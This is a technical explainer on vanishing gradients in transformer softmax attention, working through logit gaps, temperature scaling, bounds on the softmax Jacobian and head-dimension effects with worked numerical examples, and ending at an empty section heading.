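# Vanishing gradients in softmax attention: logit gaps and query, key and value temperatures

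## What are attention logits, logit gaps and temperatures?

A transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, uses attention to move information between positions in a text. For each position, the network scores the relevance of the other positions, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1 using the softmax function, and takes a weighted average of what those positions hold. When one score is far above the rest, the weights hardly respond to small changes in the scores. Training uses that response to decide how to change the parameters that produce the scores, so those parameters receive almost no correction. This is the vanishing gradient of softmax attention, and it can occur within a single layer. In the better-known vanishing gradient of recurrent networks, the training signal shrinks as it passes back through many time steps.

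Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. They wrote that they "suspect" large scores push the softmax into regions where its gradients are extremely small, so they divided the scores by a constant. A small example can define the terms needed to make this guess precise.

### From vectors to output

Transformers process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to produce the token's query, key and value. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this to a memory in which the query is a request, the keys are addresses and the values are the contents stored there.

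For one query q, with keys k_j and values v_j, the head computes:

- the raw scores, s_j = q · k_j, where the dot product multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds up the results;
- the attention logits, z_j = s_j / T, where T is the temperature;
- the attention weights, a_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_l exp(z_l), which is the softmax;
- the head output, o = Σ_j a_j v_j.

Queries and keys each have d components, where d is the head dimension. Vaswani and colleagues set T to √d because dot products tend to grow with d. Their heads had d = 64, so T was 8. The exponential in the softmax is always positive and grows fast. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, its weight is about 2.7 times as large, and if its logit is 8 higher, its weight is almost 3,000 times as large.

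An attention row consists of the weights that one query gives to all the keys it can attend to. In a model that generates text, a query can attend only to its own token and earlier ones. The head enforces this by setting the other logits to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding weights exactly zero.

This example uses the third token of a text, so three keys are visible. With d = 4, T = √4 = 2. The token's query is (1, 2, 0, 1). The values have only two components for brevity.

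| Token | Key | Raw score | Logit at T = 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

Token 1's raw score is 1·1 + 2·2 + 0·0 + 1·1 = 6. The exponentials of the three logits are 20.09, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum, 30.19, gives the weights. The output is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 1), or about (0.755, 0.335).

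Attention weights depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to every logit leaves the weights unchanged. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) gives the example of logits 760, 752 and 750. These lie within about 1 per cent of one another, but the softmax assigns the largest a weight of 0.9996.

### The path back to the parameters

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The derivative of the loss with respect to a parameter is the change in the loss per small change in that parameter, and the gradient is the list of these derivatives. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the size of its derivative, so a parameter whose derivative is close to zero barely changes, even if its value is poor.

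Several operations lie between an attention head's matrices and the loss. By the chain rule, the derivative through all of them is the product of their individual derivatives. When an operation has several inputs and outputs, its derivatives form a table called the Jacobian, with one entry for each pair of output and input. If one Jacobian in the product is close to zero, the product is usually close to zero too.

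For an attention row a, the Jacobian of the weights with respect to the logits is

J = diag(a) − aaᵀ.

The diagonal entries of J are a_j(1 − a_j), and the entry that links weight j to a different logit l is −a_j a_l. In the example, raising token 1's logit by 0.01 raises its weight by about 0.0022 and lowers the weights of tokens 2 and 3 by about 0.0016 and 0.0006. If one weight were exactly 1 and the others 0, every entry of J would be zero.

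Now suppose that the loss rises with the first component of the head output and falls equally fast with the second, so that the gradient at the output is (1, −1). Token 1, with value (1, 0), is then the wrong token to put weight on, and token 2 would be better. The correction travels back as follows:

1. From the output to the weights. The dot product of the output gradient with each value gives 1, −1 and 0: more weight on token 1 would raise the loss, more weight on token 2 would lower it.
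2. From the weights to the logits. This step multiplies by J. In the form that *FlashAttention* (2022), a widely used algorithm for computing attention on graphics processors, employs, each logit's gradient is a_j times the difference between that weight's gradient and the row's weighted average of these gradients. The average is 0.421, and the results are 0.385, −0.348 and −0.038.
3. From the logits to the query and the keys. The query's gradient is the sum of the keys, each multiplied by its logit's gradient, divided by T. That comes to (−0.155, 0.193, −0.212, 0.193). Each key's gradient is the query multiplied by that key's logit gradient, again divided by T.
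4. From the queries and keys to W_Q and W_K. The head multiplied token vectors by these matrices on the way forward, so each matrix gradient combines the token vectors with the query or key gradients and sums over all tokens.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, write out this chain for a transformer with one layer and one head. In their equations, J appears in the gradients of W_Q and W_K but not in the gradient of W_V. The values enter the computation after the softmax, so the gradient reaches them directly from the head output. Each value's gradient is the output gradient multiplied by that token's attention weight. For token 1, this gives 0.665 × (1, −1).

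*Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) describes a backward pass that computes the value gradient in a separate branch, but needs the softmax gradient before it can compute the query and key gradients. A token whose weight is almost zero passes almost no gradient to its own value, but W_V still receives a gradient from the token with the large weight, because all tokens share that matrix.

### Logit gap, saturation and entropy

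The logit gap g is the largest logit of a row minus the second largest. In the example, the raw scores 6 and 4 differ by 2, so g = 2/T. In the following table, the temperature varies while the query, keys, values and output gradient stay fixed. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared components.

| | T = 8 | T = 2 | T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | 3, 2, 1 | 24, 16, 8 |
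| Logit gap g | 0.25 | 1 | 8 |
| Largest weight | 0.419 | 0.665 | 0.9997 |
| Attention entropy | 1.078 | 0.832 | 0.003 |
| Gradient at token 1's logit | 0.380 | 0.385 | 0.0007 |
| Length of the query gradient | 0.094 | 0.378 | 0.005 |
| Length of token 1's value gradient | 0.593 | 0.941 | 1.414 |

The row at T = 0.25 is saturated. One weight is close to 1, so J is close to zero, with no entry larger than 0.0004. Almost all the weight is on the wrong token, and the gradient that should move it has nearly vanished. Between T = 2 and T = 0.25, the gradient at token 1's logit falls by a factor of about 575. The query gradient falls by a factor of only about 70, because dividing by T in step 3 now enlarges it. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) makes the same point about the Jacobian, stating that the derivative with respect to the undivided scores carries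 an extra factor of 1/T. Token 1's value gradient has grown. J shrinks exponentially as the gap widens, so it is much smaller at a gap of 8 than at a gap of 1.

The query gradient is also small at T = 8, mostly because of the division by 8. The softmax is not the cause, since the gradient at the logits is almost the same as at T = 2.

Attention entropy measures how spread out a row is:

H = −Σ_j a_j log a_j.

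The entropy H is zero when a single token has all the weight and log n when n tokens share it equally, so its maximum in the example is log 3, or 1.099. Because the maximum depends on the length of the row, *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) normalises H by dividing it by the logarithm of the number of visible tokens. The normalised entropies of the three rows above are 0.98, 0.76 and 0.003. For fixed raw scores that are not all equal, entropy always rises with temperature because weight shifts towards tokens with lower scores. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) gives the exact rule: as T rises, tokens whose raw score is above the row's weighted average lose weight, and tokens below it gain weight.

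Gap, entropy and saturation are related but not interchangeable. If two tokens in a row of a thousand tie for first place and share all the weight, entropy is 0.69 out of a possible 6.91, so the row looks very concentrated, but the gap is zero and J is as large as it can be. The gap also doesn't reflect the number of competitors. With a gap of 8, the largest weight is 0.9997 in the three-token row but only about 0.75 in a row with 999 tied runners-up. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, account for this by counting how many tokens lie within each distance of the maximum.

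### Which way "temperature" points

The term "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where a hot system spreads over many states and a cold one settles into the state of lowest energy. Similarly, a high temperature flattens an attention row and a low one sharpens it. Dividing the logits by T is the same as multiplying them by 1/T, which is called the inverse temperature. Some papers use the symbol τ for the temperature and others use it for the inverse temperature.

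Papers differ in how they use τ. In *Learning to Focus* (2025), where the model learns a temperature for each layer, and *CoANeRV* (2026), a method for representing video, τ divides the scores, so a smaller τ makes attention sharper. In *FlashBoB* (2026), τ multiplies the dot product, so a smaller τ makes attention flatter. Hayase and Karakida avoid this ambiguity by writing β for an inverse temperature that multiplies scores already divided by √d.

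The most relevant paper, *Selective Attention* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2024), also has the most confusing terminology. It defines its "query-temperature", "key-temperature" and "value-temperature" as inverse temperatures that multiply the vectors, so raising the query-temperature has the same effect as lowering T. In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, τ instead stands for the size of a weight matrix, measured as the sum of its singular values, and it also multiplies the logits.

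From here on, T always divides, and the query, key and value scales τ_Q, τ_K and τ_V always multiply. If each scale is the same for every token, the logits and the output become

z_j = τ_Q τ_K (q · k_j) / T and o = τ_V Σ_j a_j v_j.

Multiplying the queries by τ_Q and the keys by τ_K has the same effect on the row's weights as changing its temperature to T / (τ_Q τ_K). At T = 2, a query scale of 8 produces the same weights as T = 0.25 in the table, and so does a key scale of 8. If both are scaled, the factors multiply. For example, YaRN, a method for running models on longer texts than they saw in training, multiplies queries and keys by the same factor, which multiplies the logits by the square of that factor. The value scale is also called a temperature, but it changes only the size of the head output and leaves that row's logits, gap and weights unchanged.

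## Why does the softmax Jacobian shrink exponentially as the gap grows?

In the three-token example, widening the gap from 1 to 8 cut the gradient at token 1's logit by a factor of about 575. All of that drop comes from the softmax Jacobian J. Its size depends on how much attention weight lies outside the leading token, and that weight shrinks exponentially as the gap grows.

### Deriving the Jacobian

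Let n be the number of visible tokens and Z the sum of their exponentials, so that a_i = exp(z_i) / Z. A change in the logit z_j always changes Z, but it changes exp(z_i) only when j = i. The quotient rule therefore gives two cases:

- for j = i, ∂a_i/∂z_i = exp(z_i)/Z − exp(z_i)²/Z² = a_i(1 − a_i);
- for j ≠ i, ∂a_i/∂z_j = −exp(z_i) exp(z_j)/Z² = −a_i a_j.

The products a_i a_j make up the matrix aaᵀ, and the extra a_i on the diagonal makes up diag(a), so J = diag(a) − aaᵀ. Multiplying J by any vector x gives

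(Jx)_i = a_i (x_i − x̄), where x̄ = Σ_j a_j x_j.

J is symmetric, so this formula gives the resulting changes in the weights when x holds small changes in the logits, and the gradients at the logits when x holds the gradients at the weights.

The formula shows why the gradient in a saturated row is close to zero at every token. A trailing token has a weight a_i close to zero, which makes its entry small. The leading token has a weight close to 1, so the average x̄ is almost equal to that token's own x_i, and the difference x_i − x̄ is close to zero.

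Multiplying Jx by xᵀ gives xᵀJx = Σ a_i x_i² − x̄². This is the variance of x_i when token i has probability a_i. A variance is never negative, so J has no negative eigenvalues.

### From the gap to the norm

The spectral norm ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector, so the gradient at the logits is at most ‖J‖ times as long as the gradient at the weights. Because J is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, its norm equals its largest eigenvalue. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) writes this norm as the largest variance that the entries of a vector of length 1 can have under the weights a.

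Four steps link this norm to the gap:

1. ‖J‖ ≤ tr J. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. No eigenvalue is negative, so the largest cannot exceed the sum.
2. tr J = Σ a_i(1 − a_i) = 1 − Σ a_i² ≤ 1 − a_max². Leaving out every square except the largest can only raise the result.
3. 1 − a_max² = (1 + a_max)(1 − a_max) ≤ 2(1 − a_max), because a_max is at most 1.
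4. 1 − a_max ≤ (n − 1)e^(−g). Every trailing logit lies at least g below the leader's, so every trailing weight is at most e^(−g) times the leader's weight. There are n − 1 such weights.

Together they give

‖J‖ ≤ 2(n − 1)e^(−g).

Zhang and colleagues prove these steps as lemmas for a result about slow progress late in training. Sridhar and Johansen (2026) derive 2(1 − a_max) differently in *Echo*, which proposes a replacement for attention layers. They sum the absolute values in each row of J, which gives 2a_i(1 − a_i) for token i. Because J is symmetric, its norm is at most the largest of these sums.

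The absolute row sums of J also give a tighter bound. When a_max is at least 1/2, the leader's row has the largest sum, so ‖J‖ ≤ 2a_max(1 − a_max). The norm is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so ‖J‖ ≥ a_max(1 − a_max), which is half the upper bound. The runner-up alone has weight a_max e^(−g), so the lower bound implies ‖J‖ ≥ e^(−g)/4 when a_max is at least 1/2. For an attention row of fixed length, the norm itself therefore falls at the rate e^(−g), not just its upper bound.

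Since x(1 − x) is at most 1/4, each row sum is at most 1/2, and so is the norm. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* shows that a row sum approaches 1/2 when two logits are equal and far above the rest. Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that 1/2 is also the best constant when we measure the logit and weight changes in any other ℓp norm, such as the sum of absolute values.

The exponential bound therefore adds something only when it drops below 1/2, that is, when

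g > log(4(n − 1)).

That threshold is 1.4 for two tokens, 8.3 for 1,024 tokens and 13.1 for 128,000. Doubling the row length raises it by about 0.69. Below the threshold, the bound still holds but doesn't rule out any value the norm could take.

### How tight the bound is

Two kinds of row have simple exact norms. For two tokens with weights a and 1 − a, every entry of J is a(1 − a) or its negative. J stretches the vector (1, −1) by the factor

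‖J‖ = 2a(1 − a).

Now take one leader with weight a and n − 1 rivals with equal logits. The vector with 1 at the leader and −1/(n − 1) at each rival is an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is the largest:

‖J‖ = a(1 − a) n/(n − 1).

The table compares both with the bound 2(n − 1)e^(−g).

| Gap g | Two tokens: norm | Two tokens: bound | 1,024 tokens: norm | 1,024 tokens: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
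| 2 | 0.210 | 0.271 | 0.007 | 277 |
| 5 | 0.0133 | 0.0135 | 0.111 | 13.8 |
| 8 | 0.00067 | 0.00067 | 0.190 | 0.686 |
| 10 | 0.00009 | 0.00009 | 0.042 | 0.093 |
| 12 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.006 | 0.013 |

With two tokens, the bound is almost exact from a gap of 5 onwards. With 1,024 tokens, it stays too high by a factor of about two, and nearly all of the excess comes from step 1. At g = 10, the leader's weight is 0.956 and the largest eigenvalue is 0.042, but the trace also includes 1,022 tiny eigenvalues that add up to another 0.044. Steps 3 and 4 only raise the total from 0.087 to 0.093.

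In a row where many lower logits are equal, the norm of J first rises with the gap g. It peaks at about 0.25 when the top logit has exactly half the weight, which happens at g = log(n − 1), or 6.9, and then starts to decline exponentially. At a gap of 2, J is small because the weight is spread almost evenly across the row, not because the softmax is saturated.

### An exact measure of sensitivity

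The spectral norm measures changes by their Euclidean length. For attention one may prefer to ask how much weight can shift if no score moves by more than a given amount. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, by Seyed Morteza Emadi, answers this with an identity instead of a bound. Suppose that every raw score changes by at most a small amount ε, and add up the absolute changes in all the weights. To first order, the largest possible total is ε θ/T, where

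θ = 4 max_S a(S)(1 − a(S)).

Here S is any subset of the visible tokens and a(S) is its combined weight. The product a(S)(1 − a(S)) is largest when S holds half the weight, so θ measures how evenly one can split the row's weight in two. θ is 1 for an even split and 0 when a single token has all the weight.

In the proof, the total change is a convex function of the score changes, so it reaches its maximum when every score moves by the full amount, up or down. Let S be the set of tokens whose scores rise, and take T = 1 and steps of size 1. Then x is +1 on S and −1 elsewhere, and its weighted average is x̄ = 2a(S) − 1. By the formula for Jx, each token in S gains 2a_i(1 − a(S)) and each token outside it loses 2a_i a(S). The gains and the losses each add up to 2a(S)(1 − a(S)), so the total change is 4a(S)(1 − a(S)). Maximizing this over S gives θ, and dividing the scores by T contributes the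 factor 1/T. Emadi also computed both sides of the identity by exhaustive search for 500 random rows of 8 tokens and 500 of 16, and they agreed to within one part in 10¹³.

For a row with a dominant token, θ has a closed form. Suppose that one token has weight a ≥ 1/2. Any split puts this token on one side, so that side holds at least a and the other at most 1 − a. The product of the two sides shrinks as the split becomes more uneven. The best split therefore sets the dominant token against all the others, and

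θ = 4a(1 − a).

In the running example at T = 2, token 1 has weight 0.665, so θ is 0.89 and θ/T is 0.445. Raising token 1's raw score by 0.1 and lowering the other two by 0.1 changes the weights by a total of about 0.045, and token 1's gain is half of that. By step 4 of the earlier derivation, θ is at most 4(n − 1)e^(−g), so it shrinks at the same exponential rate as the norm. Unlike the norm, θ does not depend on how the remaining weight is divided among the other tokens.

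Moderate concentration has much less effect. Emadi gives the example of weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. Their entropy is lower than that of a uniform row, but θ is 1 because the first two tokens hold exactly half the weight. In general, θ ≥ 1 − a_max². This is because, when the weights are added one by one until their total passes 1/2, the last weight added is at most a_max, so the total either just before or just after adding it is within a_max/2 of 1/2. A row whose largest weight is 0.3 therefore has θ of at least 0.91.

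The spectral norm and θ disagree about flat rows. For a uniform row of 1,024 tokens, the spectral norm is 1/1024, while θ is 1. The spectral norm compares the lengths of the logit and weight changes as vectors, whereas θ compares the largest single logit change with the sum of the absolute weight changes. Moving every logit by 0.01 gives a logit change of length 0.32, but the resulting weight changes are spread thinly over all the tokens, so their length is small. For rows with a dominant token, the choice of measure hardly matters because both are proportional to 1 − a up to a small factor. Computing θ exactly for a long row is impractical because finding the most even split is a version of a well-known hard problem, so measurements during training use a lower bound from one well-chosen split.

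### Ties at the top

Suppose two tokens share the highest score and all the others score far lower. Each of the two gets weight 1/2, so the row is sharp, but the norm of J is 1/2 and θ is 1, their largest possible values.

Lowering the temperature does not break a tie, because dividing two equal scores by the same T leaves them equal. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, describe ties geometrically. For fixed keys, the space of possible queries splits into cells, one for each key that can have the highest score, and queries on the border between two cells produce a tie. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the cells and borders are the same at every temperature. Lowering the temperature only makes attention shift more abruptly from one key to the other as a query crosses a border.

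When the top two raw scores are nearly tied, the Jacobian norm stays close to its value at an exact tie until the temperature falls to about the size of the raw gap. If the scores differ by 0.01, the logit gap at T = 0.1 is 0.1, and the two-token Jacobian norm is 0.499. At T = 0.001, the gap is 10 and the norm is 0.00009.

Even when J is large, some tokens can receive almost no gradient, because each logit's gradient has that token's weight as a factor, by the formula for Jx. If two leaders tie at a logit of 20 and a third token has a logit of 0, the third token's weight is about one billionth. The head can easily learn to prefer one leader to the other, but it receives almost no signal to attend to the third token, even if that token is the right one.

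### Lowering the temperature does two things

The derivative of the weights with respect to the raw scores is J/T. Lowering T increases the factor 1/T but also widens the logit gap, which shrinks J exponentially.

With two tokens and a raw gap of Δ, the logit gap is Δ/T and the sensitivity to the raw scores is

‖J‖/T = 2a(1 − a)/T, with a = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)).

When T is much larger than Δ, the two weights are nearly equal and this is about 1/(2T), so cooling raises it. When T is much smaller than Δ, it is about (2/T)e^(−Δ/T), and the exponential wins. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition (Δ/T) tanh(Δ/2T) = 1, whose solution is Δ/T ≈ 1.54. The sensitivity therefore peaks near

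T = 0.65Δ,

where the leader has weight 0.82 and the sensitivity is about 0.45/Δ. The smaller the raw gap, the higher the peak and the lower the temperature at which it occurs.

| Temperature T | Sensitivity, raw gap 2 | Sensitivity, raw gap 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.197 | 0.250 |
| 1.3 | 0.224 | 0.385 |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.00000004 | 4.99 |
| 0.01 | below 10⁻⁸⁰ | 39.3 |
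| 0.001 | below 10⁻⁸⁰ | 0.091 |

The two rows are almost indistinguishable at T = 8, but at T = 0.1 their sensitivities differ by a factor of about 100 million. The query gradient in the three-token example rose and fell in the same way. Adding rivals moves the peak to a lower temperature, because the leader needs a wider logit gap to receive most of the row's attention weight. With one leader and 1,023 equal rivals, the peak is near T = 0.14Δ.

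Su and Liu prove a bound of this form for whole attention rows. Consider a query for which the winning key's raw score exceeds every other by at least δ. The derivative of the head output with respect to the query then has a norm of at most

(2DK/T)(n − 1)e^(−δ/T),

where K is the largest distance from the winning key to any other key, and D is the corresponding distance for the values. Both effects of cooling appear in it, as the prefactor 1/T and the exponential. The bound itself is largest at T = δ, so it guarantees a decline only below that temperature. At a tie δ is zero, the exponential equals 1, and only the growing prefactor remains.

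When the softmax derivative vanishes in this way, the head's queries and keys receive almost no gradient, but gradient still reaches the layers below. Sridhar and Johansen bound the gradient reaching lower layers by multiplying their saturation factors across layers. The product can become tiny, but it covers only the attention branches, with keys and values held fixed. As they note, each block also adds its input to the branch's output, which contributes an identity matrix to the block's derivative. Even if the branch's derivative falls to zero, the gradient passes through that addition unchanged. Gradients also reach the input through the values.

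### Why an experiment on GPT-2 found the opposite trend

One experiment seems to contradict the exponential decline. In *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) ran the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on chapters of *War and Peace*, extracted the scores from all 144 attention heads, and recomputed the attention weights at a range of temperatures. To measure sensitivity, they shifted each row of scores by a small step ε in a random direction and divided the length of the resulting change in the weights by ε. They report that this sensitivity grew as 1/T below T = 0.1 and was two orders of magnitude lower at T = 1 and above. They conclude that sharp attention makes gradients volatile, and advise against temperatures of 0.1 or less.

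Their theoretical argument starts from a near-tie. Two logit vectors differ only in their top two entries, which are a and a + ε in one and a + 2ε and a in the other. This small difference changes which entry is largest and shifts the weights by an amount of order ε/T. The argument is correct, and it describes a row in which lowering the temperature raises the sensitivity. In a row where one logit is clearly the largest, the same small step would barely change the weights.

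We cannot tell these cases apart from the published figure, because it plots a maximum. Mudarisov and colleagues averaged the sensitivity over the rows of each head and then took the largest of the 144 averages. A few near-ties can dominate the result. For example, a head might have 100 rows, 99 with a raw gap of 2 between two competing tokens and one with a raw gap of 0.001. At T = 0.1, the near-tie has a norm of 5 and the other rows have norms of almost zero, so the average is 0.05. At T = 0.01, the average is 0.5. This tenfold increase matches 1/T scaling, even though 99 per cent of the rows have almost no gradient.

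If this account is right, the steady growth points to at least one head in which a fixed share of rows has exact ties, or gaps well below the temperatures tested. If the raw gaps in a head were instead spread smoothly down to zero, the share of rows with gaps below T would shrink in proportion to T. That would cancel the growth of 1/T in each of those rows, and the average would level off. The paper does not report the gaps, so near-ties remain an inference. Plotting the median over rows next to the maximum would settle the question.

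Mudarisov and colleagues also state incorrectly that the norm of the softmax derivative is at most 1/(4T) and never more than √2. For two tied tokens, the norm is 1/(2T), which is 5 at T = 0.1 and exceeds both limits. The limit 1/(4T) is correct for a single entry of J/T. The largest possible distance between two sets of attention weights is √2, so the measured ratio cannot exceed √2/ε, where ε is the step size. The experiment used steps of 0.001, 0.1 and 10. With the largest step, the ratio cannot exceed 0.14 at any temperature, so that curve could not have followed 1/T up to the sizes the theory predicts. A step that is large compared with T jumps across the steep region around a tie instead of measuring its slope, which would also explain why smaller steps gave larger values.

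The experiment changed the temperature of a model that was already trained, so it measured how sensitive the weights are. It did not test whether training at low temperature becomes unstable. Its temperatures also divide the raw dot products, so GPT-2, whose heads have 64 components, normally runs at T = √64 = 8. The 1/T growth appeared below T = 0.1, which is 1/80 of that value.

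## How do head dimension, temperature and weight norms set the gap?

The usual temperature, T = √d, comes from a calculation about untrained heads, whose queries and keys are random. That calculation becomes less reliable with training, which aligns queries with particular keys and can enlarge the weight matrices.

### Random queries and keys

If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, each product q_i k_i also has mean 0 and variance 1. The raw score is the sum of d such products. Variances of independent terms add, so the score has variance d and standard deviation √d. Dividing it by √d makes the standard deviation 1 for every head dimension.

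Vaswani and colleagues give this argument in a footnote. As evidence that large scores do harm, they cite an earlier comparison with additive attention, which computes each score with a small neural network instead of a dot product. The two methods performed similarly at small d, but additive attention did better than unscaled dot products at large d. This result supports scaling the scores, but it doesn't establish that small gradients caused the difference.

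If the components of queries and keys have standard deviations σ_q and σ_k, the logits have standard deviation

s = σ_q σ_k √d / T.

Head dimension, temperature and the size of the weights all affect the gap through s. *Linear Log-Normal Attention with Unbiased Concentration* (Nahshan, Kampeas and Haleva, 2023) describes 1/s as the implicit temperature of a head and includes an extra term in the variance for correlations between queries and keys.

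Real models often start with s below 1. BERT, an early transformer for language understanding, has inputs with 768 components and initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the inputs have unit variance, each query or key component has variance 768 × 0.02² = 0.31, so the divided logits have a standard deviation of 0.31.

### From spread to gap

In a row of n independent Gaussian logits with standard deviation s, the density falls as exp(−z²/2s²). This factor reaches 1/n at u = s√(2 ln n), so the largest logit lies near u. At a small distance x above u, the density is lower by a factor of about exp(−ux/s²). Near the top of the row, the density therefore falls exponentially, by a factor of about e over each distance s²/u.

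An exponential tail looks the same from any starting height. Wherever the runner-up lies, the leader's distance above it therefore follows the same exponential distribution. The mean logit gap is about

s/√(2 ln n).

For n = 1,024, √(2 ln n) is 3.72 and the mean gap is about 0.27s, though the exact mean is a few per cent larger. The gap varies widely between rows, and small gaps are more common than large ones.

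The leader's weight also depends on the logits below the top two. About n·exp(−x²/2) logits lie near a height of x standard deviations, and each adds exp(sx) to the softmax sum, so their combined contribution is largest at x = s. When s is below √(2 ln n), which is 3.72 for 1,024 tokens, the row has many logits near that height, and most of the weight is spread across them. Once s exceeds this threshold, the row has no logits that high, and most of the weight falls on the few keys with the largest logits.

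Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, derive this threshold by treating an attention row as a random energy model, a system from statistical physics whose states have random energies. Their version also covers tokens that resemble one another. If the typical cosine similarity between token vectors is ρ, a fraction ρ of the score variance is common to the whole row and cancels in the softmax. The threshold then rises to

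√(2 ln n / (1 − ρ)).

For a row of 1,024 tokens with ρ = 0.78, the formula predicts the transition at a spread of about 8. When Giorlandino and Goldt tested a single attention layer on rows of that length, the transition came at a smaller spread than predicted, especially when the tokens were dissimilar. They attribute the difference to the finite length of the row.

### How close an undivided row is to one-hot

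*From Approximation to Emergence* describes large dot products as pushing the softmax into a "nearly one-hot regime" early in training, where each row puts almost all its weight on one key. We can check this for d = 64 and 1,024 unrelated tokens. Without division by a temperature T, s is 8, well above the threshold of 3.72, while T = 8 reduces it to 1.

| | Undivided, s = 8 | Divided, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
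| Mean logit gap | 2.1 | 0.27 |
| Average sum of squared weights | 0.53 | 0.003 |
| Effective number of keys | 1.9 | about 380 |
| Average largest weight | 0.66 | 0.016 |

The effective number of keys is 1 divided by the sum of squared weights, so it equals m when m keys share the weight equally. Above the threshold, the theory gives an average sum of squared weights of 1 − √(2 ln n)/s for long rows. Well below it, the average is about exp(s²)/n.

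An undivided row of this kind concentrates on roughly two keys, so calling it "one-hot" is an overstatement. In the long-row limit, the largest weight exceeds 0.9 in only about a quarter of rows and is below 0.5 in about a third. Rows of 1,024 tokens are somewhat sharper than this limit. "One-hot" is more accurate for larger heads. At d = 1,024, the undivided spread is 32 and the average sum of squared weights is 0.88.

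The softmax Jacobian J of an undivided row is therefore usually far from zero. Its trace is 1 minus the sum of squared weights, so the average trace is √(2 ln n)/s, or 0.47 at s = 8. In any single row J shrinks exponentially with the gap, but the average trace falls only as 1/s because there are always some random rows whose two largest logits are nearly equal. Only about 2 per cent of undivided rows have a gap above 8.3, where the exponential bound for 1,024 tokens begins to restrict the norm.

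The gradient does vanish for most individual keys. The leading logit is about 26, so a key with an average score has a weight of a few trillionths, and the gradient at its logit is correspondingly small. Training can therefore shift weight among the few keys that happened to score highest, but the gradient provides almost no signal about the other 1,000 or so.

Giorlandino and Goldt tested whether models can recover from such a start. They trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to fill in missing words in short stories, varying the size of the initial query and key weights. The model learned when these weights were small, but when they were large, attention entropy quickly fell to near zero and the loss stayed high. They also trained 12-layer models whose initial logit spread was 27 per cent above the threshold. These failed at all three strengths of the residual connection, which adds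 a block's input to its output. Their formula gives about five effective keys at that spread, so training can fail even when the initial attention rows are far from one-hot.

These experiments enlarged the weights instead of removing the division. The models used AdamW, an optimiser whose step size depends little on gradient size, so each step changed larger weights by a smaller fraction. This may partly explain the failure.

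### Aligned queries and keys

Once training starts, queries and keys stop being independent. As the three-token example showed, the gradient of a query is a weighted sum of the keys, so a gradient step moves the query towards keys that should receive more weight and away from keys that should receive less. The dot product of the updated query with one of these keys, k, then includes a multiple of k · k. This is the key's squared length, which grows like d because it is a sum of d positive terms.

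If the products q_i k_i have a nonzero mean c, the raw score is about cd, with random variation of order √d. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 1/√d, but training can hold the cosine at a fixed value as d grows.

In the following table, one key is aligned with the query (c = 0.25) and the others are unrelated to it. The lead is the aligned key's average logit minus the other keys' average logit, and the spread is the standard deviation of the other keys' logits.

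| Head dimension | Lead, T = √d | Spread, T = √d | Lead, T = d | Spread, T = d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 256 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 1,024 | 8 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.031 |

As the head dimension d grows, dividing the query-key dot products by √d keeps the size of the random part constant but lets the lead grow. Dividing by d keeps the lead constant and shrinks the random part.

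*Tensor Programs V* (2022) proposes T = d for this reason, as part of the maximal-update parametrisation (μP), a set of rules for scaling initial weights and learning rates with network width. μP is meant to let researchers reuse settings tuned on a small model, such as the learning rate, on a much larger one. This requires each update's effect to stay the same size as the network widens. For attention, the derivation assumes a fixed number of heads whose dimension grows with the model. If a model instead grows by adding heads of the same dimension, 1/d and 1/√d differ only by a constant factor.

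That constant still matters. If every query and key has length √d, a raw score lies between −d and d, so with T = d every logit lies between −1 and 1. No gap can then exceed 2, and the largest possible weight in a row of 1,024 tokens is 0.007. For sharper attention, a head must lengthen its queries and keys or multiply its logits by a constant. μP allows such constants. For example, one can set T = d/√d₀, which equals the usual √d at a chosen head dimension d₀. With d₀ = 64, T is 8 when d = 64, but 32 when d = 256, where √d would be 16.

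### Comparing 1/d with 1/√d

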